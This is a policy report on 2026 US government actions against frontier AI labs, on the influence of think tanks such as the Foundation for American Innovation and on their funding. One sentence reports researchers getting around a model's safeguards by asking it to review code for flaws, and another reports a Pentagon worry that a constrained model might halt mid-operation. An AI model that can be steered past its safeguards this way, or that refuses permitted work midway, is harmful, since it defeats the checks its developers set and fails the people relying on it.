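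The courts have split over two federal designations of Anthropic. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as unlawful retaliation and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

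On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

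### Mythos and the June 2 order

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, the White House was reportedly preparing guidance to let agencies use Mythos, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House also asked Anthropic not to widen access further. Officials feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government.

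The request was not legally enforceable, but refusing it would have further strained an already bad relationship. FAI's Dean Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called for an "FDA for AI", though the administration soon backed away from the idea. ITIF's Center for Data Innovation objected in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026). It warned that pre-approval would politicize AI and noted that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. The aircraft comparison is a weak argument against a review with a short deadline, such as the one Trump ordered soon afterwards.

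Trump signed that order on June 2. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it nearly identical to a draft the White House shelved in late May. But the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes one large change, a cut in the planned review window from 90 days to 30 after industry leaders complained about competition with China.

The order gave the Treasury, working with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The three agencies would also decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), they would then design a framework under which developers could choose to give the government early access for up to 30 days. The order said it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

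The Foundation for American Innovation said the order reflected Ball's case for voluntary testing. Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, was warier. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, he praised the rejection of licensing but worried that officials would gain influence by identifying frontier models and choosing "trusted partners". His worry was reasonable because outsiders can't check whether officials apply a classified test evenly.

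### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models. One of them, Fable 5, was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards and had been on public sale for three days. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

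Export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner in San Francisco as an export. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it shut off both models for everyone. R Street argued that export controls depend on physical goods that inspectors can trace, whereas customers of an online model need only an account and can easily disguise their location. This objection doesn't apply to controls on chips, which officials can count and inspect.

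Before issuing the letter, the administration had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials were reacting to Amazon researchers' discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence to contradict its account.

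The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter controlled the models themselves, not particular answers. Someone who uses a model online receives only its answers.

The government lifted the controls by July 1. Fable 5 returned gradually, while Mythos 5 was initially available only to American organizations, according to MLex (2026).

On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. This is likely, though OpenAI described the limits as part of its continuing work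 with the government.

### How the think tanks responded in June

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Politico that he saw a "vibe shift", in an interview excerpted in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He did not want "politically unfavored actors" to have to pull models off the world market on a Friday afternoon to satisfy people in the administration. He also said the government's plan to vet models was clearly "not voluntary at all".

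There is good evidence that politics played a part. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and Hegseth celebrated the decision as proof that he had been right to exclude Anthropic, according to Lawfare. OpenAI's delayed launch two weeks later suggests that officials also had a real concern about hacking. But OpenAI only postponed a wider release for 12 days, while Anthropic lost, for almost three weeks, products that people were already using.

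In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for Cato the day after the letter, Frazier (2026) argued that the government had broken rule-of-law principles. He said that the public learned of the controls from Anthropic, that nobody could have planned for them, and that their legal authority was unclear. He added that if the danger was real, other companies with similar models should have been getting letters too.

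Out of Control, the newsletter of the Abundance Institute's Neil Chilson, was just as critical of the government but less sympathetic to Anthropic. Its piece *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* compares the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk. It also says no company has done more to create panic about frontier models, and predicts that Anthropic will use the episode to get the licensing system it wants. Anthropic's statement did support a legal power to block unsafe models, but the newsletter's suggestion that the company might count the shutdown as a partial win is unconvincing, given what the company lost.

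FAI responded by preparing for more lawsuits. On June 29 it launched Frontier Legal Defense, a "rapid-response legal team" that will litigate and train lawyers who understand AI (Foundation for American Innovation, *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program*, 2026). Tim Hwang, who wrote the March brief, leads it. Its stated targets are government overreach, concentrated power and established companies that use the law to protect their profits, so it could oppose AI companies as well as defend them. It was still recruiting litigators and raising money when it launched. Hwang has since filed a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026).

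### The case for a clear law

Several of these writers concluded that informal power is worse than a clear law and that Congress should therefore write one. Londoño (2026) makes Cato's fullest case for this view in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*. He argues that even under a heavy-handed approval system, regulators would have to give public reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private under an unpublished standard. He still opposes FDA-style approval and wants a statute limited to significant risks, with checks on the regulators.

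Londoño slightly overrates formal licensing. He says an established process guarantees decisions on technical grounds, but in the same article he accuses the FDA of imposing extra reviews for political reasons.

| Government action | Legal basis | Published criteria | How the company could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from Pentagon contracts, March | Two procurement laws | Yes, in the laws | Lawsuits, with one win and one loss so far |
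| Request to limit access to Mythos, spring | None | None | Refuse and risk retaliation |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Export control rules | None for these models | Mainly private talks |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, June 26 | None cited | None | Private talks |

The last three rows support Londoño. The first fits his argument less well, because the Pentagon acted under a law that already had the protections he wants. Anthropic says Hegseth skipped the required notice, but two of three appeals judges upheld the exclusion. The law still helped Anthropic by giving it a court to go to and a standard to argue from. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes a similarly modest claim, that a statute can't stop a future administration from misbehaving but gives courts something to enforce.

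Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, which left Anthropic in a weak position in June. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that a new law would do little good unless existing export control powers also change, because an administration free to use them like this will ignore any new framework that gets in its way.

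### The case for creating no power at all

Pro-innovation think tanks also argue that officials will abuse any power to review models, so Congress shouldn't create one. Cato warned in May that pre-approval could become a "kill switch" over speech and innovation, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026). Cato has also argued that even voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice if government contracts or liability rules depend on them (Cato Institute). R Street said after June 12 that any future president could now use export controls against any AI company that became inconvenient.

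These warnings about officials' motives look accurate in hindsight, but the events don't support the case against giving the government a power to review models. The government acted against Anthropic under existing procurement and export laws, so Anthropic would have been just as exposed if Congress had refused to create any review power. The voluntary framework did not yet exist on June 12, since the agencies had until August to design the tests.

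The lack of a review law may have made things worse. Officials who thought Fable was dangerous had no ordinary procedure for stopping its release, so they improvised. A statute might not have restrained an administration already fighting Anthropic, but it would have made improvising harder to justify.

The second lesson is more persuasive as a warning about what a new law should contain. Government testers can examine a model without being able to block it, as CAISI has done since 2024. Officials with a grudge could do much more harm with a power to block releases, and a statute that added one without restricting export controls would give them two powers they could abuse.

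Congress could act on both lessons by first limiting existing powers. It could require any agency that restricts an AI model, under any law, to publish its reasons and face quick court review. Cato could support this without accepting a licensing system. The Center for American Progress already wants disclosure and judicial review for all such restrictions, but it would also give the president temporary power to impose them.

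### The position in December 2026

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Participating developers may know the terms, but the public can't tell what makes a model "covered" or what happens if a company declines.

The reviews have gone ahead regardless. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department manages them and has applied them to top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

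On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days to do its work, until around the start of February 2027.

Curi writes that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that it would slow development or reduce competition. Administration officials are counting on companies to police themselves through outside audits and reports to their boards, reasoning that companies could be punished under securities law for false statements.

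The task force's co-chair, Scott Kupor, opposes the kind of statute that Cato wants. He told Axios that rigid legislation could quickly become obsolete and that the worst mistake would be to regulate as if knowledge about AI were fixed. Thierer has long made a similar point about how little officials know, but he concludes that they should hold back, whereas Kupor's approach lets the executive branch decide case by case.

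## The Foundation for American Innovation and its route into government

Scott Kupor, who now co-chairs President Trump's AI task force, spoke at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) gala in November 2025 as head of the federal personnel office. The energy secretary and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission also spoke. More than 500 people attended, and the sponsors included several frontier AI labs, according to *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026). That is a lot of access for a think tank with about 30 employees, and FAI built it by methods that other think tanks also use.

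### From Lincoln Labs to the tech right

FAI began as Lincoln Labs. Aaron Ginn and Garrett Johnson, two veterans of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, ran it on the side while working full-time at tech start-ups, according to HuffPost's *Silicon Valley Conservatives Plan A Netroots For The Right*. FAI dates its founding to 2014, but *Republican Reboot*, by Ginn, Abrams and Johnson, gives 2013.

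Progressives had been courting technologists at conferences since 2006, and the founders wanted conservatives to catch up. They held hackathons and matched engineers with political groups. In the Washington Examiner's *How Conservatives Survive in Silicon Valley*, Ginn said that a conservative engineer at Google would probably not risk his career by joining the Heritage Foundation, but could lend it his skills at night. In those years the group mostly supplied technical labor to the conservative movement, and it began advising government on policy later.

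After about eight years, the founders left daily management to start a company, and their head of policy, Zach Graves, took over (the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Letter from Lincoln's Founders Announcing the New Leadership Team*). Graves had worked at the Cato Institute and run R Street's technology program. He is treasurer of the Institute for Progress's board, according to the National Security Institute's *Zach Graves*. He therefore has ties to three of the other seven think tanks.

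FAI's headcount nearly tripled in 2025, as revenue rose to around $20 million. By January 2026 it had more than 30 full-time employees and 27 non-resident fellows. Graves wrote in a year-end letter that FAI was becoming "the center-right's primary vehicle for shaping America's techno-industrial future" (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025).

Journalists and FAI's own staff also use the phrase "tech right" for a loose group of founders, investors and writers who want Republicans to use government to build things. In 2025, FAI staff led two letters that Cato would be unlikely to sign. One defended an Energy Department loan program against Republican budget cuts, and the other asked Congress to let the Justice Department's antitrust division keep all its merger fees.

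### Colleagues who disagree

Under FAI's open voice policy, what staff say in public need only fit the organization's "work, values, and mission" (Foundation for American Innovation). This helps FAI gain access to policymakers, because a researcher can testify or comment on a bill without waiting for colleagues to agree on a position, and a legislator who dislikes one FAI writer's opinion can call another.

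But the policy also makes FAI hard to judge. Its quarterly letters have an "Impact" section that lists government decisions matching a staff member's recommendation. With 30 people free to disagree, somebody will often have recommended whatever the government did.

Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball, FAI's best-known writers on AI, both expect AI to become extremely powerful, but they differ in how much they emphasize the state's role. Hammond, the chief economist and director of AI policy, told a House Oversight subcommittee in 2025 that the United States must act quickly to monitor AI's capabilities, secure its computing resources and adapt its institutions (Foundation for American Innovation). He also wants government to remove obstacles to using AI, partly because he thinks people will need widespread AI to defend themselves against its misuse. He therefore favors lighter rules for AI's users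 and closer attention to frontier AI companies.

Ball thinks more of the important decisions will be made inside the frontier labs. *That Untravell'd World* describes these labs as a new kind of institution and predicts that they will shape, if not fully make, some of the most important choices about governing AI. Ball also expects AI to make new forms of government possible, which goes further than saying it needs some regulation. The difference between the two men is one of emphasis, since Ball also wants federal experts to test models.

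They seem further apart on export controls. In late 2025, Ball told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that controls on chipmaking equipment cost American firms a great deal and did little to hold China back. A few months later, Hammond and Daniel King endorsed the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt matching controls. But the gap may be small. If American toolmakers are losing orders to Dutch and Japanese rivals, matching controls would address part of Ball's complaint.

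### Help with writing bills

Legislators' staff rarely have time to become experts on AI or electricity, so they ask outsiders for technical help. King's work on the bill against unauthorized distillation is one example. In Wisconsin, he and Sam Roland testified on where to build data centers, then began helping legislators with a bill on how to divide the cost of serving very large electricity customers. FAI also worked with an Iowa representative on a bill for a permitting dashboard, a website where the public can track permit applications, according to FAI's *Quarterly Update, Q1 2026* (2026). Providing this expertise for free lets FAI influence bills before opponents have seen the text.

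Spending bills give FAI an easier way to influence agencies. With each bill, appropriations committees publish a report listing what members would like agencies to do. FAI's staff send the committees written testimony asking for particular items. Drayson notes, for example, that the House report on the 2027 labor bill included King's recommendation to train more skilled workers for data centers and the power plants that serve them.

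FAI has published a manual on the method. *The Appropriations Playbook*, by FAI's governance director, Soren Dayton, and Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, explains where the main spending decisions happen and who makes them. A sentence in a committee report is a small gain, because it usually lacks the force of law and the committee gives up almost nothing by including it.

### Training policy staff

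FAI started the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship in the summer of 2025 for people early or midway through their careers. The first round was a six-week, part-time course with seminars, simulations and a weekend retreat. Later rounds lasted eight weeks. Each round has had 20 fellows from Congress, federal agencies, companies and other think tanks. They study subjects such as computing power, energy, national security and AI's effects on the family.

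Two members of the fellowship's first class took AI jobs at the White House. FAI presents this as an early success, but the program selects people who already work in Washington policy, so they might have got those jobs anyway. The fellowship more reliably gives congressional and agency staff people to call with questions about AI, and gives FAI contacts in their offices.

The AI Policy Leadership Network, which began in early 2026, is for more established people. It has almost 40 members from the executive branch, Congress, think tanks and industry, who attend off-the-record dinners in Washington and have traveled to San Francisco to meet leaders in AI development. FAI runs it with the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government. Sharing the network with two other organizers makes it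 harder for FAI to steer members toward its own opinions. The AI companies still have an advantage, because members travel to meet them.

### Dinners and FAI Action

Much of FAI's other contact with officials is private. In 2025, it held a private dinner as well as a public reception on Capitol Hill with Senator Todd Young to launch a set of industrial policy proposals (Foundation for American Innovation). Such events let officials hear from engineers and investors they might not otherwise meet, and give the investors time with officials.

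In early 2026, FAI and the venture capital firm DCVC hosted a salon on quantum computing for senior agency officials, founders and investors. The next quarter, the government announced a $2 billion investment in quantum companies and foundries. FAI said the investment validated its researchers' case (Foundation for American Innovation). There is no evidence that the salon influenced the decision, but without a public record of what the guests discussed, the public can't rule it out.

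FAI launched its lobbying affiliate, FAI Action, in March 2026 to work on energy and AI policy. Representative Josh Harder spoke at the launch party. He had recently introduced the FREEDOM Act, a permitting bill that FAI says its research contributed to.

FAI Action's lobbying has been small so far. It paid an outside firm $40,000 in the second quarter of 2026 to lobby on permitting and federal support for energy, according to *Dean Ball*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group. By comparison, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on its own lobbying and another $660,000 on outside firms in the first half of the year.

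### Dean Ball's career

The most direct route into government is to take a job there. Ball spent the first ten years of his career at policy think tanks, including the Hoover Institution, where he managed a program on state and local government. He then quit his job to write about AI full time and started his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in January 2024 (The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*). He became a research fellow at Mercatus and, briefly, a non-resident fellow at FAI.

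In mid-April 2025, Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as senior policy adviser on AI. The office has few formal powers beyond giving advice. His main task was to write the AI Action Plan, and he also led the drafting of executive orders that Trump signed the day the plan was released.

Ball later said that he wrote most of the first draft in about two weeks, while he still had time for research, and that the final version was not very different. He said the hard part was "clearance", which required every affected agency to agree. He looked for an ally in each agency, settled the main points with them privately, and used the formal meeting to confirm the agreement and work out details.

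This explains why think tanks want their people in such jobs. A new adviser with two weeks to write a national strategy will rely heavily on what he already thinks, and Ball had formed his views on AI policy at Mercatus and in his newsletter. Agencies could still object, but they were responding to his draft.

Ball left OSTP on August 11, 2025, after less than four months, and returned to FAI as a senior fellow (Dille, *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*). Over the next ten months he testified to Congress, published "Be It Enacted" and commented frequently on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

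On July 6, 2026, Dean Ball became OpenAI's head of Strategic Futures. His small team works on catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, effects on jobs, and relations between the labs and government. It drafts legislative proposals and advises on the company's internal governance. Ball reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who told Axios that the two "won't always agree on everything" (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026)).

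Ball remains a non-resident senior fellow at FAI. *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (Graves and Bodach, 2026) called his move to OpenAI "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit". Ball says that nobody at OpenAI will approve his newsletter in advance and that he would have refused the job otherwise. He makes exceptions for lawsuits and confidential plans, and he doesn't expect to differ starkly from the company's leaders.

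That promise protects him from editing, but like any employee, he may still be reluctant to criticize his employer. His two titles also create a practical problem, because a congressional aide who receives a draft bill from Ball needs to know whether it comes from a think tank or from a company that the bill would regulate.

### Other moves

Ball's boss at the White House, Michael Kratsios, served on FAI's board from 2023 to 2025 while he was a managing director at Scale AI, which sells data and software to AI developers and the military. He listed both posts in a questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee when Trump nominated him to run the science office. The Revolving Door Project credits him with bringing Ball into government.

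| Person | Earlier role | Later role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Kratsios | FAI board member; Scale AI | Director of the White House science office | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Alexei Bulazel | Non-resident senior fellow at FAI | Senior director for cyber, National Security Council | Revolving Door Project |
| Jon Askonas | Senior fellow at FAI | Policy planning staff, State Department | Revolving Door Project |
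| Sophia Brown-Heidenreich | Director of AI policy at FAI | Senior advisor at CAISI | Revolving Door Project |
| Seth Newkirk | Fellow at FAI | White House personnel office, then State Department | Revolving Door Project |
| Pavan Venkatakrishnan | Institute for Progress | Policy advisor at FAI | Foundation for American Innovation |

Some of these people had worked in government before FAI hired them. Bulazel, who joined in 2023, had been a director on the National Security Council staff, according to FAI's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q3 2023* (2023). For people like him, a think tank is partly a place to work while the other party holds the White House.

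Brown-Heidenreich's move to CAISI matters most for AI policy. She was still at FAI in early 2026, and her former colleague King has been asking Congress to give CAISI more money. FAI had good reasons to support CAISI before she went there, but its staff now have a former colleague working at an agency for which FAI seeks more funding.

### The revolving door and the shortage of expertise

Critics think these moves let the AI industry write its own rules. The Revolving Door Project points out that Ball has repeatedly supported overriding state AI laws, one of OpenAI's main lobbying aims, and that he and OpenAI both opposed SB 1047. Its *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) makes the same charge against the whole administration. It counts 12 executives or venture capitalists with large AI investments among the 13 members of the president's council of science advisers, which Kratsios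 co-chairs.

FAI hardly disputes that it is close to industry. It says the country needs "far tighter coupling between innovators and policymakers", and it has accepted money from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Its staff also helped Anthropic review how its models handle political conversations.

The evidence that industry bought Ball's opinions is weak. He opposed SB 1047 two years before OpenAI hired him, and companies naturally recruit people who already agree with them. His last months at FAI are more troubling. Ball says he had been thinking about joining a lab for "a few months" before OpenAI approached him. Those months overlap with his arguments for voluntary testing of models, and perhaps with his commentary on Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. He may have believed everything he said, but readers would have wanted to know that he was thinking about joining a lab.

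FAI's staff have also criticized its donors. In 2025, Luke Hogg published scorecards on 11 technology companies' dealings with China, and at least five of those companies have supported FAI or sponsored its events. The scorecards are good evidence that FAI is independent of its donors on China, but weaker evidence of independence on AI regulation, where its preference for light rules mostly matches the labs' interests.

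Defenders of the revolving door usually argue that government can't understand AI without people from outside. Ball's account of the White House supports this. On his first day he might have had 20 or 30 minutes for each question, such as how a department should spend $27 million on new technology before a deadline. By the end of the first month he had five at most. Officials with so little time need to know the subject before they arrive. Brown-Heidenreich has argued that understanding the leading labs requires being in the room with their engineers.

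But the same time pressure gives the critics more reason to worry. An official with five minutes will probably trust whoever has already prepared an answer, and Ball recalls 27 lobbyists and interest groups asking for meetings. The government also needs people who know AI well and have no stake in the companies. FAI's fellowships could help train them if the fellows heard from the industry's critics as often as from its engineers.

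People move between government and outside organizations under both parties. The Revolving Door Project has counted more than 100 senior Biden officials who went to AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* recounts Republican complaints about that administration. Senator Ted Cruz named the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a major funder of AI safety work, in a letter on the subject. The Examiner also gave a caution that applies to FAI: officials' ties to a think tank don't prove that it or its donors dictated their opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

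## Who funds these organizations

Charities like these eight report their income to the IRS every year, but the public copy of the form leaves out donors' names. Some gifts are still public because private foundations have to list their grants, but companies and individuals don't. A person can also give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that holds the money and later passes it on at the donor's suggestion. Public filings then show only the charity that holds the account.

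Impala's *Institute for Progress* lists Fidelity's charitable fund among the main contributors to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Grantable's *Mercatus Center Inc* shows that in 2024 the Mercatus Center received $24.6 million from the George Mason University Foundation and $6.2 million from Vanguard's charitable fund. The Mercatus Center says the university itself gives it nothing, so the foundation is presumably passing on gifts from other donors.

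R Street's donors are also hard to trace. Grantable's *R Street Institute* lists $28.3 million in grants from 58 funders between 2018 and 2025. The tax filings in ProPublica's *R Street Institute* show revenue totaling $83.6 million from 2018 to 2024, so known grants account for at most about a third of it.

### Revenue and disclosure

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year but gives no amounts. Of its 61 entries, 55 are companies or trade associations, five are foundations and one is "Anonymous".

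The Cato Institute publishes how much it receives from each type of donor but does not name the donors. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Financial Results* shows $48.1 million from individuals and $1.9 million from corporations. According to Cato's *Funding Sources*, the institute refuses government money and contract research, and its board and staff disclose conflicts of interest every year.

Some other think tanks disclose more. The Niskanen Center (2026) lists each gift of $10,000 or more with its amount, its dates and the department it supports. Brookings (2026) groups donors by gift size and does not let corporations give anonymously, so readers can see that Amazon gave between $500,000 and $999,999.

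The revenue figures in the table cover different years, and a single year may not be typical. Impala puts IFP's 2024 revenue at $1.1 million, against an operating budget of $3.4 million, and Grantable reports that IFP's assets fell 43% that year, to $3.9 million. Charities often record a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it, so revenue can drop the year after a large gift. AEI's figure comes from Impala's *American Enterprise Institute for Public Policy Research*, ITIF's from Holdings' *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* and Mercatus's from ProPublica's *Mercatus Center Inc*. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, describes the Abundance Institute as "Koch-backed". A dash marks information missing from these sources.

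| Organization | Latest revenue | Major donors disclosed | Share from industry | Disclosure policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEI | $75.4 million (2025 filing) | Curry, Kern Family and Sarah Scaife foundations | – | – |
| Cato | $74.3 million (year to March 2026) | – | 2.6% | Amounts by type of donor |
| Mercatus | $39.3 million (year to August 2024) | George Mason University Foundation, Vanguard Charitable | 2% (undated) | Percentages by type of donor |
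| Foundation for American Innovation | About $20 million (2025) | Stand Together Trust, Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | 31% | Names major donors without amounts; individuals stay anonymous |
| R Street | $15.1 million (2024) | Hewlett and Knight foundations, Energy Foundation | – | Posts tax filings but no list of donors |
| ITIF | $7.3 million (year not given) | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | – (55 of 61 listed donors) | Names donors above $10,000 without amounts |
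| Institute for Progress | $1.1 million (2024) | Coefficient Giving, Patrick and John Collison | – | – |
| Abundance Institute | – | Koch network | – | – |

### The Koch network and Coefficient Giving

Two groups of philanthropists fund several of the eight organizations. Stand Together Trust makes grants for the network that the industrialist Charles Koch built. Koch helped found Cato and sat on Mercatus's board until at least 2019, according to ProPublica's copies of the filings. Brian Hooks, who runs Stand Together, was still a Mercatus director in 2024.

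Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is one of the largest funders of AI safety research, but the $2.2 million it gave IFP in October 2021 came from its innovation policy program, according to its grant page. The Effective Altruism Forum lists other early backers of IFP, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and Emergent Ventures, a grant program that Tyler Cowen runs at Mercatus.

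The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) takes money from both groups. Its supporters also include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and early Anthropic investor who worries about extinction from AI. Its corporate supporters include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). These donors disagree about how to regulate AI, so FAI can't please them all, but it could still avoid positions that any large donor would find intolerable.

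### The Foundation for American Innovation's 2025 figures

FAI's revenue rose from $5 million in 2024 to about $20 million in 2025, by the preliminary figures the Foundation for American Innovation published in January 2026. It divides the total among three kinds of donor:

- Foundations and nonprofits: 56%, or $11.2 million
- Industry and venture capital: 31%, or $6.2 million
- Individuals: 13%, or $2.6 million

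Industry alone gave FAI more than its entire 2024 revenue. But without that money, FAI would still have had $13.8 million, nearly three times as much as the year before.

Some of the industry share comes from companies outside AI. FAI's corporate supporters include ExxonMobil, T-Mobile and First Solar, though some supporters only sponsored events. The philanthropic share probably includes some technology money. The philanthropic donors FAI lists include the Ethereum Foundation and the Filecoin Foundation, which support cryptocurrency projects, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where many technology founders keep donor-advised funds.

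A few large donors supply most of the money. FAI had more than 150 donors, with an average gift of $145,000 and a median of $25,000. If there were exactly 150, the smaller half gave at most:

75 × $25,000 = $1.9 million

That is just over 9% of $20 million. The other 75 donors gave at least $18 million, or more than $240,000 each on average. FAI doesn't publish the size of each gift, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI gave enough to fund several researchers or only enough for a table at the gala.

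### Why donors and think tanks agree

A think tank may agree with its donors because their money changed its conclusions, because they chose a group that already agreed with them, or because both reacted to the same events. Critics tend to assume the first explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Payment changes conclusions | Writers change their position after a gift, while similar writers without the gift don't |
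| Donors choose groups that already agree | The position comes before the gift, and donors leave if the position changes |
| Both respond to the same events | Donors, think tanks and people with no connection to either move at about the same time |

Adam Thierer's record fits the second explanation. He published *Permissionless Innovation* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so his basic view can't have come from their funding. That view was also close to what Charles Koch, then a Mercatus director, had believed for decades.

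The reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model fits the third. After April 2026, Dean Ball, Representative Lori Trahan and parts of the White House all became more interested in testing frontier models. They don't share a funder, but they had all just learned what Mythos could do.

These explanations can be hard to separate in IFP's early history. Open Philanthropy made its grant three months before IFP launched, and at launch IFP promised to safeguard "humanity's future". The founders may have already believed in that aim, or chosen words to suit their first large funder.

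FAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, one of its donors, against the Pentagon. Cato, which offers a rough comparison because it gets under 3% of its revenue from corporations, also supported Anthropic, but on broader grounds. Like many technology companies, Cato wants Congress to override state AI laws. Corporate donations are therefore not needed to explain either position, although some of Cato's unnamed individual donors may have made their money in technology.

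ITIF's donors include Nvidia, six other chip companies and the industry's trade association. Cato opposes many of the same chip export controls as ITIF without that support, which weakens the case that ITIF's funding explains its position. But ITIF's argument about lost revenue is also the one its donors would make, which is a good reason to check its estimates of lost sales more carefully than usual.

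Donors can still have influence without changing anyone's mind, by paying for more people who hold one opinion or for work on one subject rather than another. Because FAI has grown rapidly, Congress now hears from many more people who share its general outlook. In its 2025 impact report, the R Street Institute concedes that "no research organization is entirely free from outside influence" and says that its scholars, not its donors, set the research agenda.

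### Positions against donors' interests

The best evidence of independence is a position that costs a donor money. ITIF's Daniel Castro accepts environmental standards for data centers and wants their operators to pay a fair share of electricity costs. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft build data centers and fund ITIF. But those costs are small compared with the cost of chips, and accepting them might help the companies overcome local opposition.

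FAI staff have graded several donors on their dealings with China and asked Congress to let the Justice Department's antitrust division keep its merger fees. More money for that division is against Alphabet's interests, because the division has sued the company twice.

Criticism of a donor is weaker evidence of independence when other donors benefit. Samuel Hammond's opposition to chip sales goes against Nvidia's interests, but Nvidia isn't on FAI's published donor list. Anthropic is on the list and has asked for export controls. Similarly, FAI's defense of an Energy Department loan program conflicts with Stand Together's small-government views but could help the energy companies that support FAI.

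A harder test would be whether a think tank supports a policy that nearly all of its AI donors oppose, such as strict liability for developers. None of the eight has campaigned for such a policy. But this proves little, because observers group these organizations together partly for opposing such rules, and one that came to support them would probably be dropped from the list.

FAI currently lists who its supporters "have included", so a company on the list might have given last month or five years ago. It would help most if FAI published the date and amount of each gift, as the Niskanen Center does. Readers could then check whether FAI's writers changed their arguments after a large gift.

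### Accusations against AI safety funders

The Revolving Door Project argues that AI companies and data center developers stand to gain from the reforms that FAI and IFP propose. It supports this with a long list of quotations in which their staff ask for faster permits and more power for AI. The quotations show that the companies would benefit, but not that anyone paid for the opinions.

Critics of AI safety funding make a similar case. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fellows were working in federal agencies and for three senators who led on AI legislation. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and RAND's chief executive recommended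 to Congress that AI be licensed.

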